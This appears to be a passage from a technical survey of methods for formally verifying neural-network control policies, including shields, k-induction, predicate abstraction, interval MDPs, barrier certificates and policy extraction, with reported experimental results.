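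The shield then runs only when the input lies in one of the merged regions. Merging may add some safe inputs to these regions. Running the shield on them takes extra time but does not reduce safety.

The second step is necessary because samples can miss small unsafe areas. If 1% of a region is unsafe, the probability that 1,000 random samples all miss the unsafe part is only about 0.00004. If one part in a million is unsafe, they will almost always miss it. The proofs took about two hours per policy on a cluster with 160 processors, far longer than the other steps.

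| Task | Slowdown, full shield | Slowdown, guided shield | Steps with guided shield active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31 to 40 times | 13 to 22 times | 29 to 45% |
| Mapless Navigation | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times | 1 to 62% |

In Mapless Navigation, a robot has to find its way through an unknown arena using only its own sensors. One policy needed the shield in 2.1% of its steps, yet its runs took 1.8 times as long as without the shield. Most of the remaining delay probably came from looking up the region at every step. Corsi and colleagues skipped the proofs for this task to save time, so the guarantee rests on sampling alone and is only probabilistic.

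Even with the proofs, the shield's guarantee depends on a correct description of how the environment responds to actions. The shield picks a permitted action, which may not be the best one.

### Large networks, transformers and memory

The number of parameters does not by itself determine whether a network can be verified. The image classifier VGG16 has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 competition problems for it. Some problems allow changes to a single pixel, and others to all 150,528 input values. A small input region probably leaves most ReLUs in a known state, so the verifier has few cases left to split. α,β-CROWN solved only 38 of 60 deliberately difficult problems for much smaller image networks.

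A transformer is harder to verify because splitting its ReLUs does not make it linear. Its attention mechanism also multiplies quantities that depend on the input and applies the softmax function, which is not piecewise linear. The vision transformers in the competition are tiny, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and each colour value may change by at most 1/255 of its range. α,β-CROWN still solved only 123 of the 200 problems, while another tool, ACT, reported a proof for all 200. But the developers of the problem set had removed nearly all problems with counterexamples, so it is a poor test of whether a tool's proofs are correct.

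*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested whether small changes to a language model's internal representation of a text can change the next word fragment it predicts. The model was GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor, and it initially gave some wrong guarantees. A factor of two removed all the known ones, but at one size of change only 40% of texts then had a guarantee, compared with 54% for a factor of 1.5. The factor of two was chosen by comparing the verdicts with sampled changes and targeted attacks, so the remaining guarantees are not proofs like those from Reluplex. The survey and the competitions include no comparable result for a policy the size of a modern language model.

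When a policy is a recurrent network, its next action depends on both the current input and a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises what the network has seen so far. A one-step check must therefore determine whether any hidden state that can occur leads to a forbidden action. A solver could go through the memory states of a finite-state controller one by one, but a recurrent network's hidden state can take far too many values for that.

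Most existing tools instead unroll the network over a fixed number of steps and allow small changes to the inputs. This shows whether the policy tolerates noise in one history, but does not cover other histories. Checking every hidden state within some numerical range would cover them all, but Marzari and colleagues point out that such a range usually includes states that no real history produces, so the solver may report failures that can never happen. Nobody has found a practical way to describe exactly which states can occur.

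## Checking a neural-network policy over many steps

A policy can pass a one-step check in every state and still crash. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall. In each step it accelerates or brakes, which changes its speed by 1, and then moves forward by its new speed. Its policy brakes if the wall is at most 3 cells away and accelerates otherwise. The rule "within 3 cells of the wall, brake" therefore holds everywhere. The robot starts from a standstill, 11 cells from the wall:

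| Step | Action | Speed | Distance to the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 11 |
| 1 | accelerate | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | accelerate | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | accelerate | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | accelerate | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | brake | 3 | crash |

The mistake was to accelerate in step 4, which the rule allowed. A robot with speed v that keeps braking covers v(v − 1)/2 cells before it stops. At speed 4 it needs 6 cells, but it had one left. Small errors can also add up. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can tolerate noise at every step and still become unsafe over a long run.

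The solver therefore has to analyse the whole loop, in which the network picks an action, the environment changes the state and the network picks its next action in the new state. Let T(x, x′) be a formula that is true if the environment can move from state x to state x′ after the network's action in x. The formula contains a description of the environment and one copy of the network, encoded for a ReLU solver as in a one-step check.

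### Unrolling the loop

Bounded model checking asks whether a run can reach a bad state in exactly k steps:

start(x₀) and T(x₀, x₁) and … and T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) and bad(xₖ)

The formula contains k copies of the network. For the robot, it is unsatisfiable with up to four copies, but with five the solver finds the crash. Unrolling is a good way to find faults, but it can't prove that a policy is safe in runs of all lengths.

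Suppose a more careful robot accelerates only if it could still stop in time afterwards, and brakes otherwise. It never crashes from a standstill, but a query for 500 steps would say nothing about step 501. A technique called k-induction can close this gap. It drops the start condition and asks whether k good states in a row can lead to a bad one:

good(x₀) and … and good(xₖ₋₁) and T(x₀, x₁) and … and T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) and bad(xₖ)

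If this is unsatisfiable, and no run reaches a bad state in its first k − 1 steps, then no run ever does. For the careful robot with a top speed of 3, the proof succeeds at the third attempt:

1. With k = 1, the solver returns distance 0 and speed 3. This state is not yet a crash, but the next one is. The robot never gets into this state, but the query does not exclude it.
2. With k = 2, the solver returns distance 2 and speed 3, followed by distance 0 and speed 2, followed by a crash.
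3. With k = 3, the solver would need a state that leads to distance 2 and speed 3. The robot would have to accelerate, or hold its top speed, 5 cells from the wall, and the careful policy does neither. The formula is unsatisfiable.

If the robot has no top speed, k-induction never succeeds, because a robot that starts braking at a high enough speed can pass through any number of good states before it crashes.

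An invariant solves this problem: it is a condition that holds at the start, excludes all bad states and, if it holds in one state, also holds in the next. For the careful robot, "v(v − 1)/2 is at most the distance" is an invariant, and checking it takes only one copy of the policy. Finding an invariant is difficult because no algorithm can do so for every system.

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) presents whiRL 2.0, a tool that combines these techniques. Its predecessor, whiRL 1.0, used only bounded model checking, so it could find violations but could prove properties only under very strong assumptions, such as every run being very short. whiRL 2.0 alternates between bounded model checking and k-induction, increasing k until one of them gives an answer or time runs out, and uses Marabou to solve the queries.

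Their main test was Aurora, a policy that decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its network has 30 inputs (three measurements for each of the last ten decisions) and one hidden layer of 48 ReLU units. One requirement is that Aurora eventually increases its sending rate if conditions stay excellent. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe temporal logics, which express such requirements with operators like "always" and "eventually". For an "eventually" requirement, whiRL looks for k consecutive states that all lack the desired behaviour:

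T(x₁, x₂) and … and T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) and not good(x₁) and … and not good(xₖ)

With k = 2, the solver found this query unsatisfiable within a few seconds. Under excellent conditions, Aurora therefore increases its rate at least once in any two consecutive decisions. Checking the opposite requirement, that Aurora eventually reduces its rate when it sends data at least twice as fast as the data arrives, needed k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours. Running time can grow exponentially with the number of copies. To limit this growth, whiRL uses the overlap between consecutive inputs. After each decision, one new set of measurements enters the input and the oldest drops out.

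Aurora can also reduce its rate under excellent conditions, which it should never do. whiRL used a binary search to put an upper limit on this reduction. A similar search over bad conditions revealed differences between several versions of Aurora that earned about the same reward in training. Some versions reacted to the ratio between the highest and lowest recent measurements, and others to their absolute size, so they could behave very differently in conditions outside the training data.

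The other two policies were Pensieve, which chooses the resolution of streamed video, and DeepRM, which assigns jobs to computers. With k = 1, whiRL proved in about 20 minutes that Pensieve lowers the resolution when downloads are slow. The proof assumes that each four-second piece of video takes 4 to 15 seconds to download. For DeepRM, Amir and colleagues let the inputs for the current load take any value. They proved within seconds that with a queue of identical jobs, the policy always ranks starting the second job above waiting, even when no computer has capacity left. Earlier work had found single counterexamples to the rule that it should wait in this case, and the proof shows that the policy always breaks the rule.

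Unrolling did less well in later tests on planning problems. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023), encoded 27 policies for the model checker nuXmv. Its bounded model checking found faults in five of the six policies known to be unsafe, all within four steps of the start. None of nuXmv's methods, including one based on k-induction, proved any policy safe within 12 hours.

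A verifier can also avoid a formula with k copies of the network by computing, step by step, a region that contains every state the system could have reached. Marzari and colleagues describe a 2021 method of this kind for networks in a feedback loop. The method analyses the network only once per step, but the region also includes some unreachable states, and this excess grows as the run gets longer.

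### Grouping states by conditions

Predicate abstraction covers runs of any length without looking at whole runs. It groups states by which of a list of conditions, or predicates, they satisfy. For two groups A and B, an SMT solver then answers the query:

is there a state x in A and a state x′ in B such that T(x, x′)?

If so, the abstraction contains a step from A to B. If no sequence of these steps leads from a starting group to a group containing a bad state, the policy is safe. Each query contains only one copy of the network.

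For the careful robot with a top speed of 3, five conditions are enough: "crashed", "speed at most 1", "speed at most 2", "distance at least 1" and "distance at least 3". From a standstill, the robot can reach only six groups:

| Speed | Distances in the reachable groups |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0; 1 or 2; 3 or more |
| 2 | 1 or 2; 3 or more |
| 3 | 3 or more |

No state in these groups leads to a crash or to a group outside the table, so the robot is safe whatever distance it starts from.

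Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2022), first applied this idea to neural policies. They had to choose the conditions by hand, which *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) criticised because it makes testing much more laborious. The choice also greatly affects the running time. If there are too few conditions, each group covers a large region of the network's inputs and the queries are hard, but the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of conditions.

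The 2023 version finds the conditions automatically. It starts with a coarse abstraction and looks for a path to a bad group. If a real run follows this path, the policy is unsafe. Otherwise the path is a false alarm. Either the environment doesn't allow the sequence of actions, or it does but the network picks a different action at some step. In the second case, the tool compares the state that a real run reaches with the state in the same group that made the step look possible. If the first has distance 11 and speed 0 and the second has distance 0 and speed 3, the tool adds the conditions "distance above 0" and "speed below 3", which separate the two. With finitely many states, this refinement must eventually end in a proof or a real fault.

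Vinzent and colleagues tested the tool on moving blocks, sliding-tile puzzles and a truck that delivers packages. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units each. Some of the results were:

| Problem | Units per layer | Answer | Time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 64 | safe | 82 s | 20 |
| 6 blocks | 64 | safe | 1.6 h | 34 |
| 8 blocks | 16 | safe | 8.1 h | 64 |
| 8 blocks | 32 | none | over 12 h | – |
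| 8-puzzle | 64 | safe | 11.7 h | 128 |
| Truck | 64 | unsafe | 1.4 s | 12 |

The tool proved 14 of the 27 policies safe, found faults in six and reached no answer for seven. It usually stopped scaling at around 80 conditions, with exceptions such as the 8-puzzle. It solved seven more problems when it first explored the groups that most resemble a bad state.

These tests treated every outcome of an action as possible at any time. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) adds probabilities. Its method checks whether the probability of ever reaching a bad state from the worst starting state can exceed a limit. If an action has several possible sets of outcomes, the method also assumes the worst set.

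False alarms are harder to recognise in this setting, because a violation usually consists of many paths whose probabilities together exceed the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.3 and the abstraction contains two paths to a bad state, each with probability 0.2. Both may correspond to real runs, but if they are possible only from different starting states, their probabilities don't add up to 0.4. The tool then has to add a condition that separates these starting states. In several tests it had to collect more than 10,000 paths.

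With 12 hours and 4 GB of memory per policy, the tool completed the analysis for 16 of 32 policies. Ten of these reach a bad state with probability at least 0.95 from the worst start. For the other six, the tool narrowed the probability to an interval at most 0.04 wide. For example, it took about two hours to find an interval of 0.17 to 0.19 for a policy with 64 units per layer that moves four blocks. Of the 16 incomplete analyses, five still gave an interval narrower than 0.3, but for all four truck policies the interval was 0.1 to 1, which is hardly useful.

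Ordinary probabilistic model checkers did much worse than the new method. Vinzent and colleagues translated the networks into the input languages of five tools, including Storm and PRISM. Only Storm solved a problem, and just one, in 180 seconds compared with less than 80 for the new method. A general model checker has to build the states one by one or handle the network as an ordinary part of the system, and neither works well here.

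### Regions with ranges of probabilities

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms train policies that choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. When states consist of real numbers, these probabilities can differ for each one. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) group the states into regions and give each action a range of probabilities that covers the whole region. The result is an interval MDP, whose transitions have ranges of probabilities instead of exact values.

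To bound the probability of failure, the method assumes the worst at every step. Let Uₖ(R) be the bound for a run of k steps from region R. It is 1 if R contains a failure state, and U₀(R) is 0 otherwise. For longer runs,

Uₖ(R) = the maximum over the parts of R, and over the probabilities p allowed there, of Σ p(R′) · Uₖ₋₁(R′)

The sum runs over the possible next regions R′, and the probabilities p(R′) must add up to 1. Bacci and Parker prove that Uₖ(R) is at least the true probability of failure within k steps from any state in R.

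Splitting a region tightens the bound, because the worst probability and the worst outcome often belong to different states. Suppose a randomised version of the robot accelerates with probability at most 0.3 in some region. Accelerating leads to failure with probability at most 0.5, and braking with probability at most 0.1. The bound is 0.3 · 0.5 + 0.7 · 0.1 = 0.22. Now split the region in two:

- Near the wall, the robot accelerates with probability at most 0.1, and accelerating leads to failure with probability at most 0.5. The bound is 0.1 · 0.5 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.14.
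- Farther away, it accelerates with probability at most 0.3, but this leads to failure with probability at most 0.2. The bound is 0.3 · 0.2 + 0.7 · 0.1 = 0.13.

The bound for the whole region falls from 0.22 to 0.14.

The network computes a score for each action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Bacci and Parker use mixed-integer linear programming, with a binary variable for each ReLU, to find the highest and lowest score of each action in a region. An action's probability is at most the value softmax gives when its own score is at its highest and all the others are at their lowest. For the other actions, the formula printed in the paper uses 1 minus the lowest score instead of the lowest score, which is probably a misprint. With two actions, if one score can be as high as 1 and the other as low as 0, the correct upper bound is about 0.73, but the printed formula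 gives 0.5.

The method splits the region if the range for some action is too wide. It first evaluates the policy at 1,000 random points. These samples may show that a split is needed, and they indicate where to cut. The slower exact calculation is needed only when the sampled values look similar enough.

The experiments used three control problems and networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units. The number of steps is typically the largest the method could handle in three hours. "Merging" means the method reuses an earlier region when a new one lies inside it.

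| Problem | Steps | Shape of regions | Merging | Bound on failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 20 | rectangles | yes | 0.63 | 30 min |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | rectangles | no | 0.006 | 91 min |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | octagons | yes | 0 | 33 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagons | yes | 0.078 | 60 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagons | no | 0.031 | 152 min |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | rectangles | yes | 0.057 | 71 min |

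The policy for the ball is the same in all three rows, so the bound of 0.63 comes entirely from the coarse abstraction. With octagons, which fit the reachable states better, the method proved that the ball keeps bouncing for all 20 steps. A high upper bound therefore does not show that a policy is unsafe; that would require a lower bound, which the method does not give.

Building the regions takes most of the time. Each step creates new regions, and a more precise abstraction needs more of them, so the method can check only short runs. For the pendulum, using finer splitting or other shapes exceeded the time limit even with six steps. According to Vinzent and colleagues, a 2025 method by Yang and others for randomised policies also covers only a finite number of steps.

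### Certificates

A certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state, chosen so that checking a condition on single steps proves a property of entire runs. The three main kinds serve different purposes.

| Certificate | Conditions | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function B | B ≤ 0 at the start; B > 0 in unsafe states; if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0 | The run never becomes unsafe |
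| Lyapunov function V | V = 0 at the target and V > 0 elsewhere; V(x′) < V(x) away from the target | The run approaches the target, under mild technical conditions |
| Supermartingale V | V ≥ 0 everywhere; V ≥ 1 in unsafe states; from a safe state, V does not rise on average | The probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most the starting value of V |

For the robot and the wall, B = v(v − 1)/2 − d is a barrier function, where d is the distance. It expresses the same invariant as before. The solver looks for a violation of the third condition:

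B(x) ≤ 0 and T(x, x′) and B(x′) > 0

This is unsatisfiable for the careful policy, even without a top speed. For the first policy, the solver can return distance 5 and speed 3, where B is −2. The policy accelerates there, which raises B to 5.

The four-cell robot example from the beginning of the report shows how a supermartingale works. For the north-then-east policy, let V be 0.25 at the start, 0.125 in the north-west cell, 1 in the pit and 0 at the goal. The average value after one step is 0.8 · 0.125 + 0.1 · 0.25 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.225 from the start and 0.1 · 0.125 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.1125 from the north-west cell. Neither average exceeds the value of V in the current cell, so the robot falls into the pit with probability at most 0.25, the value at the start. The exact probability is 17/81, about 0.21. A certificate can be valid without being exact, so a learned approximation can serve as one.

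For more complicated systems, researchers often represent the certificate by a second neural network and train it in a loop:

1. The learner picks sample states and trains the certificate to satisfy the conditions there.
2. A solver searches all states in a given region for a violation.
3. If there is none, the certificate is valid. Otherwise the learner adds the violating state to its samples and continues training.

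The loop may never end. If it keeps failing, the policy may be unsafe, the certificate network may be too small, or the training may have gone badly.

Linear arithmetic is not enough for step 2 if the environment's equations contain sines, for example, or if the network uses smooth functions instead of ReLUs. No algorithm can decide all formulas with sines over the real numbers. The solver dReal therefore answers a slightly weaker question on bounded ranges. The user chooses a small number δ, and dReal returns one of two answers:

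- "Unsatisfiable" means that the formula has no solution. This answer is exact.
- "δ-satisfiable" means that the formula has a solution if every constraint is loosened by δ.

A solver that always returns one of these answers is called delta-complete. For example, x² ≤ −0.0001 has no solution, but with δ = 0.001 the loosened constraint x² ≤ 0.0009 does, so dReal may answer "δ-satisfiable". In the loop above, an "unsatisfiable" answer proves that the certificate is valid, while a reported violation may be a false alarm. False alarms are a problem for Lyapunov functions close to the target, where V falls by less than δ per step. Users therefore usually exclude a small area around the target, which the proof does not cover.

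Several recent methods replace parts of this loop. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) checks certificates with the kind of bounds that α,β-CROWN uses for networks. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) learns a certificate together with a controller and checks the conditions with branch and bound on a graphics processor. Bounds on the network's second and third derivatives let each check cover a larger region. The method worked on six simulated systems with disturbances. But as with parameter lifting, the time needed for splitting grows rapidly with the number of variables, and very large systems still cannot be checked.

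*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains the certificate on entire regions instead of single states and bounds how badly the conditions could fail in each region. If the training error reaches zero, the certificate is valid, so no separate solver is needed. Each training step takes polynomial time, and the method outperformed earlier ones on most benchmarks, especially those with many state variables. The bounds are conservative, so the error may stay above zero even when a valid certificate exists.

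Language models can also propose certificates. The older numerical approach searches for a polynomial and leads to an NP-hard problem. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026) reports that a language model fine-tuned to write barrier functions succeeded more often and took less time than numerical and neural methods. *LLM2Cert* (2026) combines a language model with SMT solvers and the proof checker Lean. The model can be unreliable as long as a sound checker examines every proposal.

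### How the four methods compare

The experiments use different systems, so their running times are not directly comparable. The experiments do show what each method requires and what it has achieved so far.

| Method | What must be known about the environment | Length of run | Among the largest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolling and k-induction | Which states can follow each action | k steps, or any length if the induction succeeds | Aurora: 30 inputs, 48 units, k = 5 |
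| Predicate abstraction | Exact rules for bounded whole-number variables, with probabilities if the question involves them | Any | 8-puzzle: two layers of 64 units, 128 conditions |
| Interval MDPs | A formula for the next state | 6 to 20 steps | Cruise control: two layers of 64 units, 7 steps |
| Certificates | A formula for the next state, plus limits or probabilities for disturbances | Any | Six simulated systems with disturbances |

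Unrolling can work with the least information about the environment. The proofs about Aurora use only the rule that measurements move through the input window and the assumption that conditions stay good or stay bad. They need no model of the internet because the requirements concern how Aurora reacts to its own measurements. A proof that Aurora never overloads a connection would need a model of how its sending rate affects the connection.

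Certificates seem to offer the most, since they cover runs of any length and continuous states. But Delgrange (2026) objects in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that methods for learning them during training either need an accurate model or fully known, differentiable dynamics, or do not scale to large problems. Marzari and colleagues add that a learned certificate is itself a neural network that needs verifying, so part of the difficulty only moves from the policy to the certificate.

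For small systems with whole-number states, predicate abstraction has the strongest results, because it doesn't require guessing a certificate and has proved policies safe for runs of any length. The networks it has verified are still small, with at most 128 hidden units in total, compared with 300 in the aircraft networks that tools can now check for single decisions within seconds.

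## Replacing a neural network with a policy a solver can check

One way around the limit on network size is to train a network, extract a simpler policy that imitates it, then verify and deploy the simpler policy. This policy can be a decision tree, a short program or a finite-state controller.

The proof then covers the simple policy but not the network. Suppose a network controls the robot that drives towards a wall. It picks the same action as the careful policy in every state except one, where it accelerates when the robot is 5 cells from the wall at speed 3. A robot that starts from a standstill 11 cells away reaches this state and crashes, even though the proof about the careful policy is still correct. Anyone who wants to keep the network has to confine it to the states that the proof covers.

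### Imitating a network with a decision tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which extracts decision trees. Recording the network's own runs and training a tree on them does not work well, because the tree's mistakes lead to states that the network never visits and for which there are no examples. VIPER therefore uses the loop of an older imitation algorithm, DAGGER:

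1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits. In the first round this is the network, and later it is the latest tree.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add it to the examples from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from these examples, choosing a state more often if a mistake there costs more.
4. Train a new tree and return to step 1.

VIPER adds step 3. The weight of a state is the expected reward if the network acts, minus the expected reward if the worst action is taken first and the network acts afterwards. For the robot, states far from the wall have small weights because either action is harmless there, while the state with speed 3 and distance 5 has a large weight. Bastani and colleagues also construct an MDP where one policy differs from the best policy in a single state and earns nothing, while another differs in almost every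 state and earns nearly the maximum.

The weights make the trees much smaller. On the Atari game Pong, with positions and speeds as inputs instead of images, VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes for a perfect score and DAGGER's needed 7,967.

Bastani and colleagues could not prove that this tree always wins, because they had no model of the Atari game. They instead used a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent. The network played it perfectly in 50 test runs, and VIPER extracted a 31-node tree that also scored perfectly. The tree's tests are linear and the ball moves in straight lines between bounces, so the whole game can be expressed in linear arithmetic. It is enough to show that a ball starting in the upper half returns there within 40 steps, since the same argument then applies again. Z3 found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle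 moves back and forth and misses it.

Bastani and colleagues examined this case and added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action when it arises. Making the paddle slightly longer also solved the problem. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the policy never loses. The original network did not have this fault, but they could not tell whether it had others.

The proof for cart-pole, where a moving cart has to balance a pole, is weaker. Although the tree has just three nodes, the proof covers only ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics.

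### A verified program as a shield

In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) extract short programs made of linear formulas from a neural network. For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, one such program sets the control action to −12.05η − 5.87ω. A random search finds the coefficients. It shifts them slightly in a random direction and its opposite, runs both versions, and moves towards the one that acts more like the network, with a large penalty for unsafe states.

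The method then looks for a barrier function that proves the program safe. This is usually a polynomial of degree 4, and a numerical solver finds its coefficients. The states where the polynomial is at most 0 form a region that the program never leaves. Z3 checks whether the regions found so far cover all starting states. An uncovered starting state is a counterexample, and the method searches for another formula that is safe in a neighbourhood around it. If the proof fails, the method halves the size of the neighbourhood and tries again.

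Each success adds a branch to the program. For an oscillator with position x and speed y, the first formula was 0.39x − 1.41y. Its region did not include the starting state x = 2.249, y = 2, so the method added a second formula, 0.88x − 2.34y. Together, the two regions covered every starting state. The loop may never end, because the neighbourhoods can become arbitrarily small.

The program can replace the network, but Zhu and colleagues mainly use it as a shield, as Corsi and colleagues later did with verified regions. At each step, the shield predicts the next state under the network's action. If that state lies in the proven region, the network acts. Otherwise the program acts, which keeps the system in the region. The network can differ from the program inside the region, so the combination inherits the program's safety but not its other properties. The guarantee depends on the equations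 used for the prediction.

The evaluation covered 15 control problems, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. The last two columns show the average number of steps until the system settled.

| Problem | Failures without shield | Interventions | Extra running time | Shielded network | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC motor | 0 | 0 | 2% | 11.9 | 12.2 |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 10% | 44 | 59 |
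| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 6% | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 5% | 146 | 514 |
| Filtered oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 21% | 694 | 1,135 |

The shield prevented every failure and added less than 10% to the running time on all problems except the filtered oscillator. On that problem, the network kept steering back towards the unsafe states, and about a quarter of the shield's interventions were unnecessary.

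A higher-degree polynomial can describe a larger safe region, but it takes longer to evaluate. For the self-driving car, going from degree 4 to degree 8 reduced the interventions by only 4% and raised the extra running time from 7% to 27%. With eight cars driving in a line, the solver found no suitable degree-8 polynomial within two hours.

### Scaling the shield

Xiong and Jagannathan (2021), in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared the 2019 tool with a new method on 20 linear systems. The older tool found no verified controller for 13 of them within an hour. They argue that imitation often fails when the network is trained for goals besides safety, because the simple controller then has to copy behaviour that is hard to verify.

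Their method therefore builds the shield without using the network. It generates linear controllers with a standard technique from control theory and searches for a safe sequence of them, switching every 100 steps. To verify a sequence, it calculates which states the system could reach at each step. The largest system it verified within the one-hour limit was 32 copies of a helicopter model, with 896 variables in total. This took about 50 minutes on average, and 64 copies exceeded the limit. The method requires linear dynamics and bounded noise, and its guarantee covers 500 or 1,000 steps, whereas a barrier function covers runs of any length.

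Xiong and Jagannathan also kept the shield on during training. Training with the shield caused no safety violations, while ordinary training caused some on every benchmark and more than 3.5 million on one. The shielded networks earned more reward than ordinary ones on 19 of the 23 benchmarks in the paper's results table.

### Finite-state controllers from recurrent networks

In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) make a recurrent network's hidden state small enough to check by compressing it to B numbers, each −1, 0 or 1, so there are at most 3ᴮ memory states. They then build a finite-state controller by running the modified network and recording which memory state follows which. A model checker can evaluate this controller on the POMDP.

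If the controller does not meet the requirement, either it has too little memory or the network needs more training. The method decides which by checking the controller's choices in the states that cause the failure. If these choices are nearly random, the network gets more training data from those states, and if they are clear, the controller gets more memory. One sentence in the paper states the opposite rule, but the worked example follows this one. In that example, the agent cannot tell three states apart, and always going up reaches the goal with probability 1/3. The choice is clear but wrong, so the method adds a second memory state. The new controller alternates between up and down and reaches the required probability of 0.9.

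The controllers in the experiments had between 2 and 16 memory states. On a navigation problem with 160,000 states, a controller with nine memory states succeeded with probability 0.98 after about 2.3 hours of computation. An existing solver ran out of memory on a version with 625 states. Carr and colleagues describe their results as within 2% of the optimum, but their table shows larger gaps. In one maze, the controller's expected cost was 13.29, compared with 12.04 for another solver.

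*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses newer training algorithms and extracts the controller from the network's recorded behaviour alone. Storm computes the controller's exact value, whereas simulation can only estimate the network's value. For a set of POMDPs, PAYNT finds the one on which the controller performs worst, as in the gradient method of Galesloot and colleagues, but the network then trains on all the worst cases found so far. The method outperformed leading solvers on problems with large state spaces.

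### Learning a controller from a planner

A controller can also imitate a planner, with no network at all. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, use DESPOT, a program that simulates possible futures and recommends an action for a given history of observations. Their tool CPLUS adapts L*, a classic algorithm that learns a finite automaton by asking questions:

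1. CPLUS asks the planner for actions after various histories and builds a small controller that fits the answers.
2. Storm checks whether the controller stays safe with a probability above the threshold. If so, the search ends.
3. Otherwise Storm returns a set of unsafe runs that together exceed the permitted probability of failure.
4. CPLUS looks for a point in these runs where the planner would have acted differently. It adds this case to its questions and returns to step 1.

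In one example, a robot starts at the left edge of a grid four cells wide, and each move succeeds with probability 0.9. The robot must stay safe forever with probability above 0.7. The first controller always moves right, so the robot leaves the grid within four steps with probability 0.9⁴, about 0.66. On the fourth move, the planner would have gone up instead. The next controller uses four memory states to count three moves right, then moves up and down between two safe cells. All three moves right succeed with probability 0.729, which is above the required 0.7.

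A controller that passes step 2 is correct even if the planner is unreliable. CPLUS is certain to find one if the planner's recommendations form a finite-state policy that exceeds the threshold by some margin. Otherwise, it may stop without finding one or run forever. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that if any policy stays safe with a probability above the threshold, some finite-state controller does too, so restricting the search to finite-state controllers does not rule out a solution.

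The table shows some results with a 10-minute limit. In the card problems, the player has to work out which card is missing from a deck or appears twice.

| Problem | CPLUS | PAYNT | Storm's own planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 50 moves right, then down | 139 s | none | 1 s |
| Missing card, deck of five | 45 s | none | 8 s |
| Duplicate card, deck of five | none | none | 93 s |
| Random 20 × 20 grids, threshold 0.5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

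CPLUS does better than PAYNT when the controller needs a lot of memory. The corridor controller has 53 memory states, far more than PAYNT can search. On the random grids, one memory state was usually enough, and PAYNT took about a hundredth of a second. Storm was faster than CPLUS on the corridor and the cards, but its policies can be large. When CPLUS used Storm's policy for the missing card in place of the planner, it reduced 919 states to a controller with 47.

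### Compressing a policy that is already optimal

If a model checker can solve the MDP, it can supply the policy to imitate. To turn this policy into a decision tree, dtControl picks the test that best separates states with different actions, then repeats this on both sides until all states in each leaf have the same action. The tree reproduces the policy exactly, so it loses no value, but it also includes decisions that don't matter.

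The July 2026 version by Kinská and colleagues leaves out many of these decisions by ignoring states that the policy never reaches and states where even the worst behaviour would cause less than the permitted loss ε. Of 38 benchmarks, 15 had a tree with at most 15 nodes when no loss was allowed, 28 when ε was 0.000001 and 30 when it was 0.01. Part of the increase from 15 to 28 comes from rounding problems that prevented some of the runs with no loss allowed.

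The largest reductions occur where the choice of action barely affects whether the requirement is met. For a protocol in which five processes compete for a resource, the older dtControl produced 171,373 nodes and the new version produced one, because every choice in every reachable state was optimal. A network protocol shows a more typical reduction, from 125 nodes to five with a loss of 0.000001, and to three with a loss of 0.01. Whether a loss of 0.01 is acceptable depends on the requirement, and it would be far too large if the requirement allowed a collision in only one run in a thousand.

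### Do small policies perform too poorly?

The main objection to extraction, raised in *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), is that the extracted tree performs poorly if no tree approximates the network well. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree earned 96% of the network's reward but needed 9,757 nodes, and Bastani and colleagues report no proof about it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that people cannot work through such deep trees themselves. Zhu and colleagues' programs were small and verified but took up to 3.5 times as many steps as the shielded networks.

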